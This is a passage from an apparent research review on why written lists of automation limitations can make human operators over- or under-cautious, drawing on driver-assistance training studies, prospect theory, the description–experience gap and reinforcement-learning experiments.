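A negative criterion can be the right one. Half the clips needed a takeover, so the rarity term in the formula for the best criterion, (1 − p)/p, equals 1, and the best criterion is negative whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm. A missed takeover can end in a crash, while an unnecessary one usually takes only a little effort. Some leaning towards taking over was therefore probably right for these clips, and the viewers of the limitation video may have been closer to the best criterion than the others.

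The systems fail much less often in ordinary driving. Of the 25 participants who used them between the two sessions, only three reported meeting a limitation. If one scene in 200 needs a takeover, the rarity term is 199, so a negative criterion is justified only if a miss is more than 199 times as bad as an unnecessary takeover. That may be true of a collision at speed but not of a brief drift towards the edge of the lane. The experiment therefore shows that a list of limitations made people more cautious than the alternative did, but not that it made them too cautious.

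The experiment also had no group that watched no video, so some of the change from the first test to the second may have come from seeing the same clips again. That would not explain the difference between the groups, but the videos' formats may have contributed to it. The limitation video used still pictures, while the responsibility video had moving scenes and footage of a driver. DeGuzman acknowledges that participants may have found one video more engaging.

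### Too many limitations, or permission to look away

A driver who decides not to use a system never has to choose when to take over, so the researchers also asked participants how interested they were in using the systems. Just after training, 44% of the newcomers who had watched the limitation video were less interested than before, compared with 13% in each of the other groups. This result suggests most strongly that a list puts people off, but the 44% was only seven people out of 16. The researchers found no significant association between interest and either the type of video or previous experience. However, they tested those two factors separately, so they did not directly test whether newcomers who saw the list differed from everyone else.

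In interviews, 15 viewers of the limitation video said there were too many limitations, which was the group's most common complaint about the systems. Two newcomers did not intend to use either system because they thought too much could go wrong and saw no clear benefit. One objected that there were "just too many negative possibilities". A video that spent more time on what the systems are good for might have partly answered this objection.

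However, the limitation video did not lead more people to plan to use the systems less. Five of its viewers said they would, compared with seven viewers of the responsibility video. Those in the responsibility group said they would avoid the systems where they seemed unsuitable, such as in bad weather or on busy roads. Three of the five in the limitation group gave similar answers, and the other two were the newcomers who rejected the systems altogether.

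Nine participants drew the opposite lesson, saying that after the training they would do more things other than driving while the systems were on. Two of them, newcomers who had watched the limitation video, reasoned that because they now knew where the systems fail, they could tell where it was safe to be distracted. One of the two compared being in a situation where the system should work to having a green light.

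This reasoning is safe only if the list is complete, and the lists that drivers get often aren't. In the earlier survey, eight of the 21 manufacturers whose cars participants owned did not mention in their manuals that adaptive cruise control has limited braking power. The same list can therefore make one reader too cautious and another not cautious enough. Averaging the criterion across the whole group would partly hide both reactions.

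### What drivers did in the simulator

People may behave differently at the wheel than they say they would when shown a dashcam clip. In the third study, 40 drivers used both systems in a simulator. Thirteen had watched a version of the limitation video, 13 a version of the responsibility video, and 14 no video. For all of them, a monitor displayed a warning symbol after they had looked away from the road for three seconds and beeped after four. They could also do a side task on a tablet beside the wheel.

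Each driver faced eight events in which traffic ahead braked or another car moved into the lane. The systems could slow the car in time in four of them, and the driver had to act in the other four. If a list of limitations made drivers expect failure everywhere, they should have taken over more often, especially in the events the systems could handle.

Training had no significant effect on whether drivers took over (p = .40), regardless of whether the event required it (p = .68 for the interaction). This result is not decisive, because drivers took over in 250 of the 291 events analysed, which left little room for a list of limitations to increase takeovers.

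In the thesis, drivers who had watched the responsibility video took over earlier than those who had watched the limitation video (p < .001) or neither (p = .04). DeGuzman reports no significant difference in takeover timing between the limitation group and the untrained group.

DeGuzman and Donmez later published the experiment with a larger sample of 47 participants as *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024). In the abstract, they report that the limitation group took over more slowly than both the responsibility group and the untrained group, but they no longer mention that responsibility training led to faster takeovers than no training. So the finding that a list was worse than no training comes only from the larger sample, and a few additional drivers were enough to change which comparisons were significant. In both versions,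 drivers who had seen the list took over more slowly than those who had learned about their responsibility.

Slower takeovers were not measurably more dangerous in the thesis. The smallest gap to the vehicle ahead did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .45), and the 16 collisions were too few to analyse separately. Earlier takeovers are not always better, either. The responsibility group took over earlier whether or not the systems could have coped, so on this measure the drivers who saw the video with fewer warnings were more cautious.

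### Why stated caution and behaviour differed

The two experiments don't fit the idea that a list increases a single tendency towards caution. If it did, people who lean towards taking over in the clips should also take over sooner on the road. The experiments had different participants, so nobody knows whether the same person would show both reactions, but there are several ways to reconcile the results.

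The most plausible explanation is that the clips measured only what people decide once they are looking at a scene, while in the simulator they also had to notice it. Before any sign of trouble appeared, the responsibility group made 75% fewer glances of three seconds or longer at the side task than the untrained group, and 65% fewer than the limitation group. The responsibility group also spent more time than the limitation group looking at clues that an event was coming. DeGuzman found no such benefit from the limitation video. So a list may make people quicker to doubt the system when they are watching, but no more likely to watch. The responsibility video, by contrast, had shown a driver crash while looking at a phone.

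The tendency may also have worn off before it could affect the driving. When the simulator drivers answered a knowledge questionnaire 90 minutes to two hours after the training, the groups' criteria did not differ significantly. By then, the drivers had experienced the systems, including two sudden braking events in a practice drive.

Another possibility is that drivers who had seen the list felt safe in situations it left out. The researchers could check this because both videos covered cars changing lanes but not sudden braking. A false sense of security should have made the limitation group especially slow in the braking events. The thesis reports no significant sign of this (p = .57), though the groups were small. Drivers may also have lost time comparing the traffic with a long remembered list, but neither experiment tested that.

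The simulator experiment could not show whether a list of limitations makes people avoid the systems, because the researchers told participants to use them as much as possible. All the groups did so, with cruise control on 82% of the time on average. In the interviews, which are more informative on this point, two people said they would never switch the systems on.

### Evidence that a list need not discourage use

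Later researchers sometimes cite this literature as if it had established the effect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, cite Krampell and colleagues (2020) as finding that awareness of limitations may make drivers less willing to rely on a system. As DeGuzman describes that experiment, drivers who had trained with videos and a simulator as well as a manual were more inclined to take over in situations that required it. Such training is meant to have that result, so it isn't evidence of excess caution. The experiment also relied on what drivers said they would do.

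Some results suggest the opposite. Zhang and colleagues divided 36 middle-aged and older drivers, none of whom had used driver-assistance systems, into three groups. One read extracts from owners' manuals, another read a short illustrated summary of what the systems do and where they fail, and the third practised in a simulator. On real roads, the drivers who had read the summary switched on lane keeping 1.4 times as often as those who had read the manuals, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. They also scored higher on a quiz about the systems.

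A clear account of limits can therefore go together with more use. But every group received some information about limits, so the experiment doesn't show whether such information raises or lowers use compared with none. The number of activations is also an ambiguous measure of use, because a driver who keeps switching the system off in doubtful moments and then on again will have a higher count than one who leaves it on for the whole journey.

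Zheng and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating what a list of limitations may lack. In a simulator study, some drivers received basic training on adaptive cruise control, including its limitations, and others received the same training plus an explanation of the driver's role and responsibility. According to DeGuzman, the second group trusted the system more and used it for a larger share of the drive. Both groups had learned about the limitations, so the added explanation probably made the difference. The result does not show that learning about the limitations alone had reduced use, which would require a comparison with drivers who had not learned about them.

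DeGuzman suggests combining the two approaches when there is time for a longer lesson, and prefers responsibility-focused training when there isn't. Length matters because drivers can usually skip such training. The AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* examines whether they will choose to use it.

Wang and colleagues tested a combined approach with 48 novice drivers in a simulated car with more advanced automation, which let them do other tasks but prompted them to take over when necessary. One group learned only how to operate the system. A second also learned about its limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibility. A third received the same training as the second and also practised takeovers. The second and third groups looked back at the road and took over faster than the first (p < .0001), but the three groups did not differ in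 trust.

Teaching limits together with responsibility made these drivers respond faster without making them more distrustful. The experiment cannot show whether the teaching also made them more likely to intervene unnecessarily, because the researchers measured only how drivers responded to takeover requests.

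## Why might a described failure weigh more than its real risk?

Drivers who watched the limitation video were more inclined to take control. That makes sense if a system fails often or its failures are serious. A written warning may make a failure seem more likely than it is, and may also make it seem more serious to an operator who has read about it in advance. For decades, psychologists have studied how people judge likelihood, mostly with gambles. There is much less evidence on how people judge the seriousness of a failure.

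### How people weigh a small stated probability

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979, describes how people choose between options when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. People tend to choose as if unlikely outcomes were more likely than stated. The theory therefore replaces each probability with a "decision weight", which measures the outcome's influence on the choice. This weight is separate from what the person believes the probability to be, so someone can know that an agent fails 2% of the time and still act as if the rate were higher.

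Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated these weights from the choices of 25 graduate students, who repeatedly chose between a gamble and a series of sure amounts. They fitted a curve of this form:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is its weight, and γ sets the amount of distortion. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The median estimate of γ for losses was 0.69.

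For a stated failure rate of 2%, 0.02^0.69 is about 0.067 and 0.98^0.69 is about 0.986. Their sum raised to the power 1/0.69 is about 1.078. Dividing 0.067 by 1.078 gives about 0.062, so the reader acts as if the agent failed about 6% of the time.

| Stated failure rate | Weight in the decision | Weight divided by stated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 2% | 6.2% | 3.1 |
| 5% | 11.1% | 2.2 |
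| 10% | 17.0% | 1.7 |
| 25% | 29.4% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 39.2% | 1.0 |

The exaggeration is greatest for the rarest failures, so accurately stating the failure rate would damage the reputation of a very reliable agent most. At a true rate of 2%, a miss must be 49 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify a neutral criterion. An operator who treats the rate as 6.2% will adopt that criterion when a miss is only 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

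These figures are rough. Tversky and Kahneman call the fit reasonably good for probabilities between 5% and 95%, which excludes 2%. Their data at 1% are mixed. The students considered a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a sure loss of $14, three and a half times the expected loss, but a 1% chance of losing $200 only as bad as a sure loss of $3, one and a half times the expected loss. The theory also assumes that each extra dollar lost hurts slightly less than the one before, which partly offsets the exaggeration. With the researchers' estimate of that effect, a 2% chance of losing $100 is as bad as a sure loss of about $4.30, roughly double the expected $2.

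People also differ in how they respond to small risks. When the probability of a loss was 10% or less, the 25 students as a group avoided the gamble in 80% of their choices, but two of them preferred to gamble in 80% of theirs.

### What people conclude from trying something themselves

People who read the odds often choose differently from people who learn them by observing outcomes, a difference called the description–experience gap. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) demonstrated it with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities of two options. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, one for each option, and each press showed a random outcome from that option. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money.

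One of the six problems resembles a decision about whether to leave an agent alone. Students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who had pressed the buttons. The gamble's expected loss was 3.2 points, so the cautious choice was slightly better, and most of the students who had pressed the buttons chose the worse option. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

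Hertwig and colleagues attribute much of the gap to small samples. The students pressed the two buttons a median of 15 times in total per problem. In so few draws, a rare outcome may never appear, and 78% of the students saw it less often than its probability would suggest.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, later combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in experiments of this kind. They confirmed the gap and found that small samples were its largest cause. The gap remained when they removed nearly all sampling error, so it must have other causes too. They found signs that people weight probabilities differently when they read them than when they learn them from experience, but only in choices between a risky option and a safe one.

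The typical gap is also smaller than 36 points. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives the meta-analysis's average as 18.7 percentage points when one option is safe and 7 when both are risky. Manual control is seldom safe in this sense, because a pilot who switches off an autopilot can also crash. Operators who bear this in mind should show the smaller gap, though those who think of manual control as the safe choice may show the larger one.

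The same reasoning suggests that practice alone can make people too bold. Suppose an agent fails in 2% of uses, independently each time. The probability of seeing no failure in 20 uses is 0.98^20, or 0.67, so about two-thirds of operators would finish a 20-use practice session without seeing the agent fail, and might conclude that it hardly ever does. An operator would need 35 uses to have about an even chance of seeing a failure.

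A short practice session can leave most operators too bold, but the remaining third could come away too cautious. About 27% of operators would see exactly one failure, which looks like a rate of 5%, and about 6% would see two or more. A failure may also make a stronger impression than a success. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), which tracked people's trust from moment to moment, found that failures of automation changed it more than successes did. Hertwig and Wulff describe a "hot-stove effect", in which people who get a very bad result early on avoid the same action afterwards.

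The practice group's early preference for Auto in the aircraft game fits this account. But the agent in that game followed fixed rules and had no set failure rate, so the theory makes no numerical prediction about it.

### Warnings that give no rate

Most documents give no failure rate. An operator who reads that an agent "may misjudge crowded scenes" has no probability to overweight and must first estimate one. To do that, they need to know how often the scenes in their own work are crowded and how often the agent misjudges such scenes. Without those figures, they face what economists call uncertainty or ambiguity.

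Long lists can inflate these estimates. According to support theory, which Hertwig and Wulff use to explain the effect of such warnings, people judge a danger to be more likely when a description breaks it down into parts. A warning that second-hand smoke harms health will seem to describe a greater risk if it names asthma attacks, lung cancer and heart disease. Similarly, an agent might fail in 2% of uses for 20 reasons, each causing failure in about 0.1% of uses. A reader who sees all 20 on a list and allows only 1% for each will expect the agent to fail in about 18% of uses, which is nine times too high even before any overweighting of small probabilities. Hertwig and Wulff point out that the two errors can reinforce each other.

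Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Hertwig and Wulff cite an experiment in which people who imagined events such as being arrested for armed robbery then judged those events more likely. Illustrated lists of failures, like the one in the limitation video, may have a similar effect.

A described failure can also weigh too much because documents usually describe the agent's errors but not the operator's. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of parents deciding on a vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Between 2 and 16 in every 10,000 vaccinated children have a seizure caused by fever. Parents who read only about this risk may give it too much weight and refuse the vaccine. If they also read how often rubella harms unborn children, they may overweight that risk too, and the vaccine's side effect will no longer stand out. Similarly, an operator who reads only about the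 agent's errors may give them too much weight and prefer manual control even where the agent is better.

A warning that doesn't say how often a failure happens won't always make readers cautious. They can dismiss it, especially if nothing has gone wrong for them so far. Others may avoid the system simply because they don't know the odds. Not knowing the odds, more than overestimating the risk, seems to have made six participants in the aircraft game hesitate to use Auto.

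### Do people treat automated aids this way?

Two groups of researchers have compared what people read about an automated aid with what they learn by using it. Neither found the pattern expected if people overweight described failures.

*The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which participants were asked to identify phishing emails with the help of an automated detector. The researchers varied the detector's reliability, the difficulty of the task, whether participants received a description of the reliability, and whether they received feedback on their decisions.

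The researchers measured trust both by what participants reported and by what they did. An earlier abstract from the same project, *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context* (Chen, Proctor and Li, 2016), defines the behavioural measure as whether participants comply with the system's warnings. Feedback brought both measures closer to the detector's actual reliability, while the description raised only reported trust.

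If the description had made participants overweight the detector's errors, it should have lowered their trust. They may instead have found a reliability figure reassuring, since it gives how often a system is right, whereas a list of limitations covers only the ways it can go wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that the description–experience gap extends from rare events to common ones. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* had also reported a gap for outcomes as likely as heads or tails. Overweighting of rare events can't explain a gap for common events, so the phishing result doesn't confirm that overweighting affects how people use automation.

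Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, tested what happens when the description is wrong. They ran two experiments, one lasting two days and the other four. Participants did two tasks at once with an automated aid that was always 75% reliable. The researchers told some participants that it was 90% reliable, some 75% and others 60%.

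At first, participants expected the aid to be as reliable as they had been told. After the first day, the estimates of those given the inflated figure no longer differed from the aid's actual reliability. Those given the understated figure underrated the aid until the end of both experiments. However, the groups used the aid in much the same way, and their use stayed level or increased with experience. Barg-Walkow and Rogers conclude that incorrect statements about reliability don't appear to affect use.

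Their result shows that a low reliability figure can lastingly change what people believe about a system without much effect on what they do. It is weak evidence about probability weighting, because the failure rates were too high. People who heard that the aid was 60% reliable expected it to fail 40% of the time, and the weighting function gives a 40% chance of loss a weight of 39%, so the theory predicts almost no exaggeration in that group. The group's low opinion of the aid also came from a false figure, whereas the concern about documentation is that true figures may have too much influence.

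A closer test would use an aid that fails in only 1% or 2% of cases. Researchers would tell some participants the true rate, let others discover it, and compare how often each group overrode the aid. They would need long sessions or many participants, because most people would never see a failure in a short session.

### Why a documented failure may cost the operator more

An operator can judge the probability of a failure perfectly and still be too cautious for the organisation's purposes. An operator who lets an agent act has a reasonable excuse if it fails in a way that nobody had foreseen. But if a document had described the failure, a manager or an accident investigator can ask why the operator ignored the warning, and the operator may receive more of the blame for the same damage. An unnecessary takeover rarely leads to blame, since the only loss may be a little time that nobody notices.

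Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2019), who studied managers in public administration, use the term "defensive decision" for when a manager passes over the option that seems best for the organisation in favour of one that better protects the manager. By analogy, an operator may take over from a reliable agent because a takeover is easier to justify afterwards. This operator would still take over if given better statistics on the agent's failures.

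An invented example shows how blame could combine with overweighting. Suppose an agent fails in 2% of cases, a miss harms the organisation 10 times as much as a false alarm, and the operator's sensitivity (d′) is 1.35. Suppose also that the operator expects to be blamed for a miss after ignoring a documented risk, and that this blame is as bad as another 40 false alarms. For the operator, a miss is then as bad as 50 false alarms. The table gives the criterion (c) that would seem best to the operator, and the share of cases the agent could have handled alone in which the operator would then intervene.

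| How the operator sees the task | Criterion (c) | Unnecessary interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate 2%, a miss costs 10 | +1.18 | 3% |
| Failure rate treated as 6.2%, a miss costs 10 | +0.30 | 16% |
| Failure rate 2%, a miss costs 50 | −0.01 | 25% |
| Failure rate treated as 6.2%, a miss costs 50 | −0.89 | 59% |

The top row is best for the organisation. An operator who both overweights the failure and fears blame would take over in more than half of the cases the agent could handle. An experimenter who saw only the takeovers could not tell whether overweighting or fear of blame caused them.

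Documentation might also protect operators from blame. If a document says the agent is reliable in clear weather, an operator who lets it fly in those conditions can point to the document if something goes wrong. The effect probably depends on whether the document says where the operator may rely on the agent as well as where it may fail.

### Experiments on stakes and responsibility

There is some evidence that responsibility can make people less likely to use good advice. *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) describes a survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues, in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and led to less appropriate reliance on AI. Haduong and Smith note that the managers reported their own behaviour and were not observed.

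Haduong and Smith's own experiment suggests the opposite. They analysed the work of 85 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After each judgement, participants saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. The researchers selected the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them, and did not tell participants how accurate it was. Forty participants received a flat fee. For the other 45, each mistake could take 80 cents from a possible $2 bonus in the high-stakes half of the task, and 10 cents from a possible $1 bonus in the low-stakes half.

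When the stakes were high, participants corrected their own mistakes in response to good advice more often than those paid a flat fee (p = 0.008). The two groups were about equally good at resisting bad advice (p = 0.995). When the stakes were low, participants resisted bad advice less well than the flat-fee group (p = 0.013). So having more to lose from an error did not make people avoid the AI's advice. However, the effects were very small, and accuracy was no better than guessing, at 48% with the flat fee and 49% with the bonus. Scores on a standard risk-aversion questionnaire did not usefully predict who would follow the advice.

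The experiment raised the penalty for mistakes, but participants lost the same amount whether they followed bad advice or rejected good advice, so neither choice was the defensive one. An operator who fears blame does have a defensive choice, because one of these mistakes is much harder to excuse than the other.

Participants in *Knowing When to Pass* (Elder et al., 2022) also had money at stake. They decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, with advice from a more reliable AI, a less reliable AI, or no AI. The more reliable advice increased accuracy and d′ but had no effect on c, so here too, better information about individual cases did not change people's general leaning. Overall, the advice had little influence on how much risk people took, and they used it less than they should have. However, the researchers did not vary whether anyone would hold participants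 responsible for a loss.

The driving studies come closer to testing the effect of responsibility. Drivers may have taken over earlier after the responsibility video because it made a miss seem more serious. But in Zheng and colleagues' study, drivers who learned about their responsibility used the system more, so feeling more responsible doesn't necessarily discourage use. No driver in either study was threatened with blame for a failure they had read about.

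None of these experiments varied documentation and accountability together, so they provide no direct evidence that written warnings make operators too cautious by making them fear blame. Talone's (2019) doctoral dissertation on robot teammates, *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, deals with two related factors, but a task can be risky without exposing anyone to blame.

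A direct test would need four groups. Half of the participants would read documentation of the agent's failures. Half of those who read it, and half of those who didn't, would have to justify their mistakes to a reviewer who knew whether they had read it. If the documentation increases caution by making failures seem foreseeable, it should shift the criterion more among people who face the reviewer. If it only makes failures seem more likely, the shift should be about the same whether or not people face the reviewer.

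## Why might the caution last once work begins?

Working with an agent should correct a mistaken first impression if the operator sees how well the agent performs. In the phishing experiments, feedback brought people's trust closer to the detector's actual reliability. But an operator who heeds a warning may never see the evidence against it, or may discount that evidence.

### Avoiding a mode stops people learning about it

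People who learn by trial tend to drop whatever turns out badly. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Denrell and March called one consequence of this the hot stove effect. They offered it as an alternative to the usual view that people and organisations avoid risk and change because of their character.

The effect arises because experience corrects only some mistakes, as Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Someone who overrates an option will choose it, see disappointing results and think again, but someone who underrates it will avoid it and so see no results that could change their mind.

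A document could start this off. Suppose a drone pilot reads about the weaknesses of one of her agent's modes and becomes as doubtful as if she had seen it succeed in six of ten trials. She therefore estimates its success rate at 0.60. She will use the mode only if her estimate is above 0.70, which is about her success rate by hand. The true rate is 0.90, but she never tries the mode, so her estimate stays at 0.60.

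Now suppose her employer requires her to try the mode ten times, and it succeeds nine times. Counting the document as ten trials, she now has 15 successes in 20. Her estimate rises to 0.75, and she starts using the mode.

A colleague who overestimates a mode's success rate doesn't need such a rule. Suppose he puts the rate for another mode at 8/10 when it is really 0.50. He uses the mode, sees five successes in ten trials, lowers his estimate to 13/20 (0.65), and stops using it.

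The required trials won't always overcome the pilot's caution. She needs at least nine successes in ten to raise her estimate of the success rate above 0.70, and a mode with a true rate of 0.90 has only a 74% chance of achieving that. The number of trials she needs also depends on how much weight she gives the document. At the true success rate, she needs more than five trials to change her mind if she gives it the weight of ten trials, and more than fifty if she gives it the weight of a hundred.

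Denrell shows that the bias appears even when a bad impression only makes people try an option less often, whereas earlier theory assumed that they stop trying it. This matters for the aircraft game because readers of the document used Auto less than the other groups but did not abandon it. Denrell also notes good experimental support for the bias in individuals, and psychologists have used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are.

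The effect can also spread between people. In Denrell's example of online reviews, customers avoid badly reviewed products, so few people buy them and write reviews that might correct the bad ones. Operators who warn each other against using a mode could prolong its poor reputation in the same way.

In the human–AI studies, the hot stove effect best fits the six players who would not risk trying Auto in a scored round. It could also apply to the two newcomers to driver assistance who rejected both systems after watching the list of limitations, because they would never find out how well the systems work on their own roads.

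The caution should be less likely to last with systems that only give advice. A person who ignores a phishing warning can still learn from feedback that the warning was right, but a pilot who leaves a mode off doesn't see what it would have done.

### How early failures can look like a dislike of risk

People who stop trying options that did badly can also seem risk-averse, even if they don't dislike risk. Suppose one option always earns 100 points, and another earns 40 or 180 with equal probability. The variable option is better on average, at 110 points. But if people try each option once and then stick with whichever did better, half of them will get 40 points from the variable option and choose the safe one from then on.

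*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) uses a computer model of memory to study how such experiences affect reliance. The model simulates an operator who searches aerial images for a target. On each trial, the operator can ask for a hint from an automated assistant, which answers at once but is right only 70% of the time, or from a human commander, who is always right but takes five seconds. Information about the assistant's data, such as how old they are and how many sensors produced them, helps the operator predict when the assistant will be wrong.

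The simulated operator stores the situation, choice and outcome of each trial. It predicts a choice's outcome by averaging past outcomes, giving more weight to those from similar situations and to frequent or recent ones. In the formula for a memory's strength, each past occurrence counts for t^−0.5, where t is the time since it happened, so an occurrence four times as old counts half as much. The operator then chooses the source of help with the shortest predicted search time. With no added failures, the model's choices were similar to those of 16 human participants in an earlier experiment.

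The researchers then made the assistant fail more often, which lowered its average reliability from 70% to about 63%. They spread the extra failures evenly across the trials in some simulations and put the same number into the first third of the trials in others. The table shows how often the simulated operators chose the commander instead of the assistant.

| Information about the assistant's data | No extra failures | Extra failures spread evenly | Extra failures in the first third |
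|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | 28% | 40% | 49% |
| Number of sensors | 32% | 40% | 49% |
| Both | 19% | 27% | 34% |

When the extra failures came in the middle third, the results were much the same as when they were spread evenly. So early failures made a difference because they came before the operator had built up a record of successes, not because they came close together.

Early failures can make caution last because the operator has few other results to weigh them against. If the drone pilot saw two failures in a row right after her ten required trials, her estimate of the mode's reliability would fall to 15/22, or 0.68, and she would stop using it. If she first used it another 50 times with 45 successes, the same two failures would only lower her estimate to 60/72, or 0.83.

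No people took part in the simulations with extra failures, so the figures in the table are predictions. It is also unclear whether early failures lowered the simulated operators' estimates of the assistant's reliability. Lebiere and colleagues write that they did, but the estimates listed in their paper are slightly higher with the extra failures than without them.

Under the model, reading a document could act like early experience. The researchers started it with three invented memories, including one of the assistant failing. They point out that a real operator could form such memories in a short practice session or by thinking about the instructions. A reader who vividly imagines 20 listed failures might begin work with something like 20 bad memories. These would fade as new ones formed, but only if the reader kept using the system.

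### When people discount evidence against what they have read

An operator who does use a mode may still underweight its successes. In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) told people something false about a set of options, then had them choose repeatedly between those options, which had different probabilities of reward. People kept following the false information even though the results contradicted it.

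Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018) replicated the finding in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*. They analysed the choices of 103 people who learned, over 240 trials, which symbol in each of three pairs was correct more often. Before the task, the screen showed them one of the worse symbols with the words "This symbol has the best chance of being correct."

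The researchers' regression implies that a typical participant chose the better symbol about 43% of the time in the pair with misleading advice, compared with about 66% in an equally difficult pair without advice. Participants improved in every block of trials, so seeing the results weakened the advice's effect but didn't eliminate it. In a final test without feedback, they chose the falsely praised symbol over another that had been rewarded just as rarely about 83% of the time.

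The advice also influenced some people for longer than others. Seven participants who shared an uncommon combination of two gene variants made no measurable progress on the misleading pair, and all seven chose the praised symbol every time in the final comparison. This group is too small to establish that the gene variants caused the difference.

Doll and colleagues explain the persistence by the way people learn from each result. In a standard learning model, a person updates an estimate after every trial:

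new estimate = old estimate + a × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The parameter *a* sets how far one result moves the estimate. In the version with bias, *a* is larger when the outcome agrees with the instruction and smaller when it doesn't.

Applied to a warning, this would make failures count for more and successes for less. If p is the true success rate, the estimate settles on average at

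(p × a for successes) / (p × a for successes + (1 − p) × a for failures).

Suppose the pilot uses her mode regularly, and it succeeds 90% of the time. Without bias, her estimate would settle at 0.90. If the warning halves the effect of each success and doubles the effect of each failure, it would settle at 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69. This is just below the 0.70 she requires to use the mode, so she would tend to give it up despite its good record.

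Tardiff and colleagues found that their data fitted a different model better, one in which people learn correctly how often each symbol pays off but add a fixed bonus to the recommended one whenever they choose. A warning would instead subtract a fixed penalty. If the penalty were 25 percentage points, the pilot would know that the mode succeeds 90% of the time but treat it as if it succeeded 65% of the time, so she would leave it off.

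Researchers disagree about which account is right. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* cites computational and brain-imaging results as evidence that instructions affect how people process outcomes rather than the decision itself. The difference matters because better statistics about the mode might help an operator who misjudges its record but would do little for one who already knows it.

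Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiment on automated aids fits biased learning better. Participants who had read a reliability figure that was too low still underrated the aid after up to four days, although they used it about as much as the other participants did. Avoidance can't explain their low estimates, because they kept seeing the aid work. A penalty at the moment of choice can't explain them either, because it would have reduced their use of the aid and left their estimates accurate.

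Tardiff and colleagues falsely praised a poor option, but a warning may make people avoid a good one, and people may respond differently to the two. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* examines learning about unpleasant outcomes, which is closer to what happens with a warning. Instructions affected activity in some brain regions involved in this learning but not in the amygdala. The result makes an effect of warnings plausible, but brain activity doesn't show whether an operator would keep avoiding a useful mode.

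### When one good method ends the search

Operators may also ignore a mode without thinking badly of it, because the document has already given them a plan that works. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, studied how teaching affects children's exploration of a toy. As Glessmer (2015) recounts in *Can there be "too much" instruction?*, they divided 85 preschoolers into four groups. The experimenter told one group she would explain how the toy worked, demonstrated one function and exclaimed "This is how my toy works!" Other children saw her interrupt the lesson, or an adult who did not seem to know the toy.

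Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that children who are taught about a toy waste less effort on irrelevant actions but are also less likely to discover anything new. Exploring less is sensible if the teacher knows the toy and wants to be helpful, since such a teacher would probably have mentioned any other interesting function. Readers of a document may reason the same way about its writers. Adults who expect documents to be incomplete may not, and the experiment did not test them.

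Adults can also get stuck on a method simply because it has worked. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people worked out how to measure amounts of water with three jars. After several problems with the same long solution, they got one that also had a short solution, such as measuring 20 units with jars that held 23, 49 and 3. Many filled the 49-unit jar and poured off 23, then 3, then 3 again, although they could have filled the 23-unit jar and poured off 3.

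People may be less likely to keep looking for a better method when their present one works well. *The road not taken* describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people chose between two options that gave a reward equally often. One option appeared more often at the start, which led participants to think it was better. When both options gave a reward 75% of the time, people settled on their favourite early and kept their false belief to the end. When both gave a reward only 25% of the time, people tried the two about equally and corrected the mistake.

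This could explain why some readers in the aircraft game kept to the safe plan, which worked well enough that they had little reason to look for another.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could compare the explanations by showing operators who avoid a mode recordings of what it would have done in their place. They would then ask the operators how often they think the mode succeeds, and see whether the operators start using it. Another group would read a document that recommends a different plan and contains no warning. The table gives the results each explanation predicts.

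| Explanation | Estimate of the mode after the recordings | Use of the mode after the recordings | Same avoidance without a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance prevents learning | Accurate | Rises | No |
| People discount successes | Too low | Stays low | No |
| The warning affects only the choice | Accurate | Stays low | No |
| One good plan ends the search | Accurate | Rises | Yes |

More than one process may affect the same person. If a pilot discounts successes, her estimate may fall below the level at which she would use the mode. Once she stops using it, she will see no more successes. The recordings would then only partly restore her use of the mode, and researchers would need many operators to separate the two causes.

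### Evidence that the caution fades

Drivers who had watched the list of limitations were no longer significantly more cautious at the follow-up, at least four weeks later. Most participants didn't use the systems in the meantime, so good experiences with them can't fully explain the change. Feedback on the clips can't explain it either, because participants received none.

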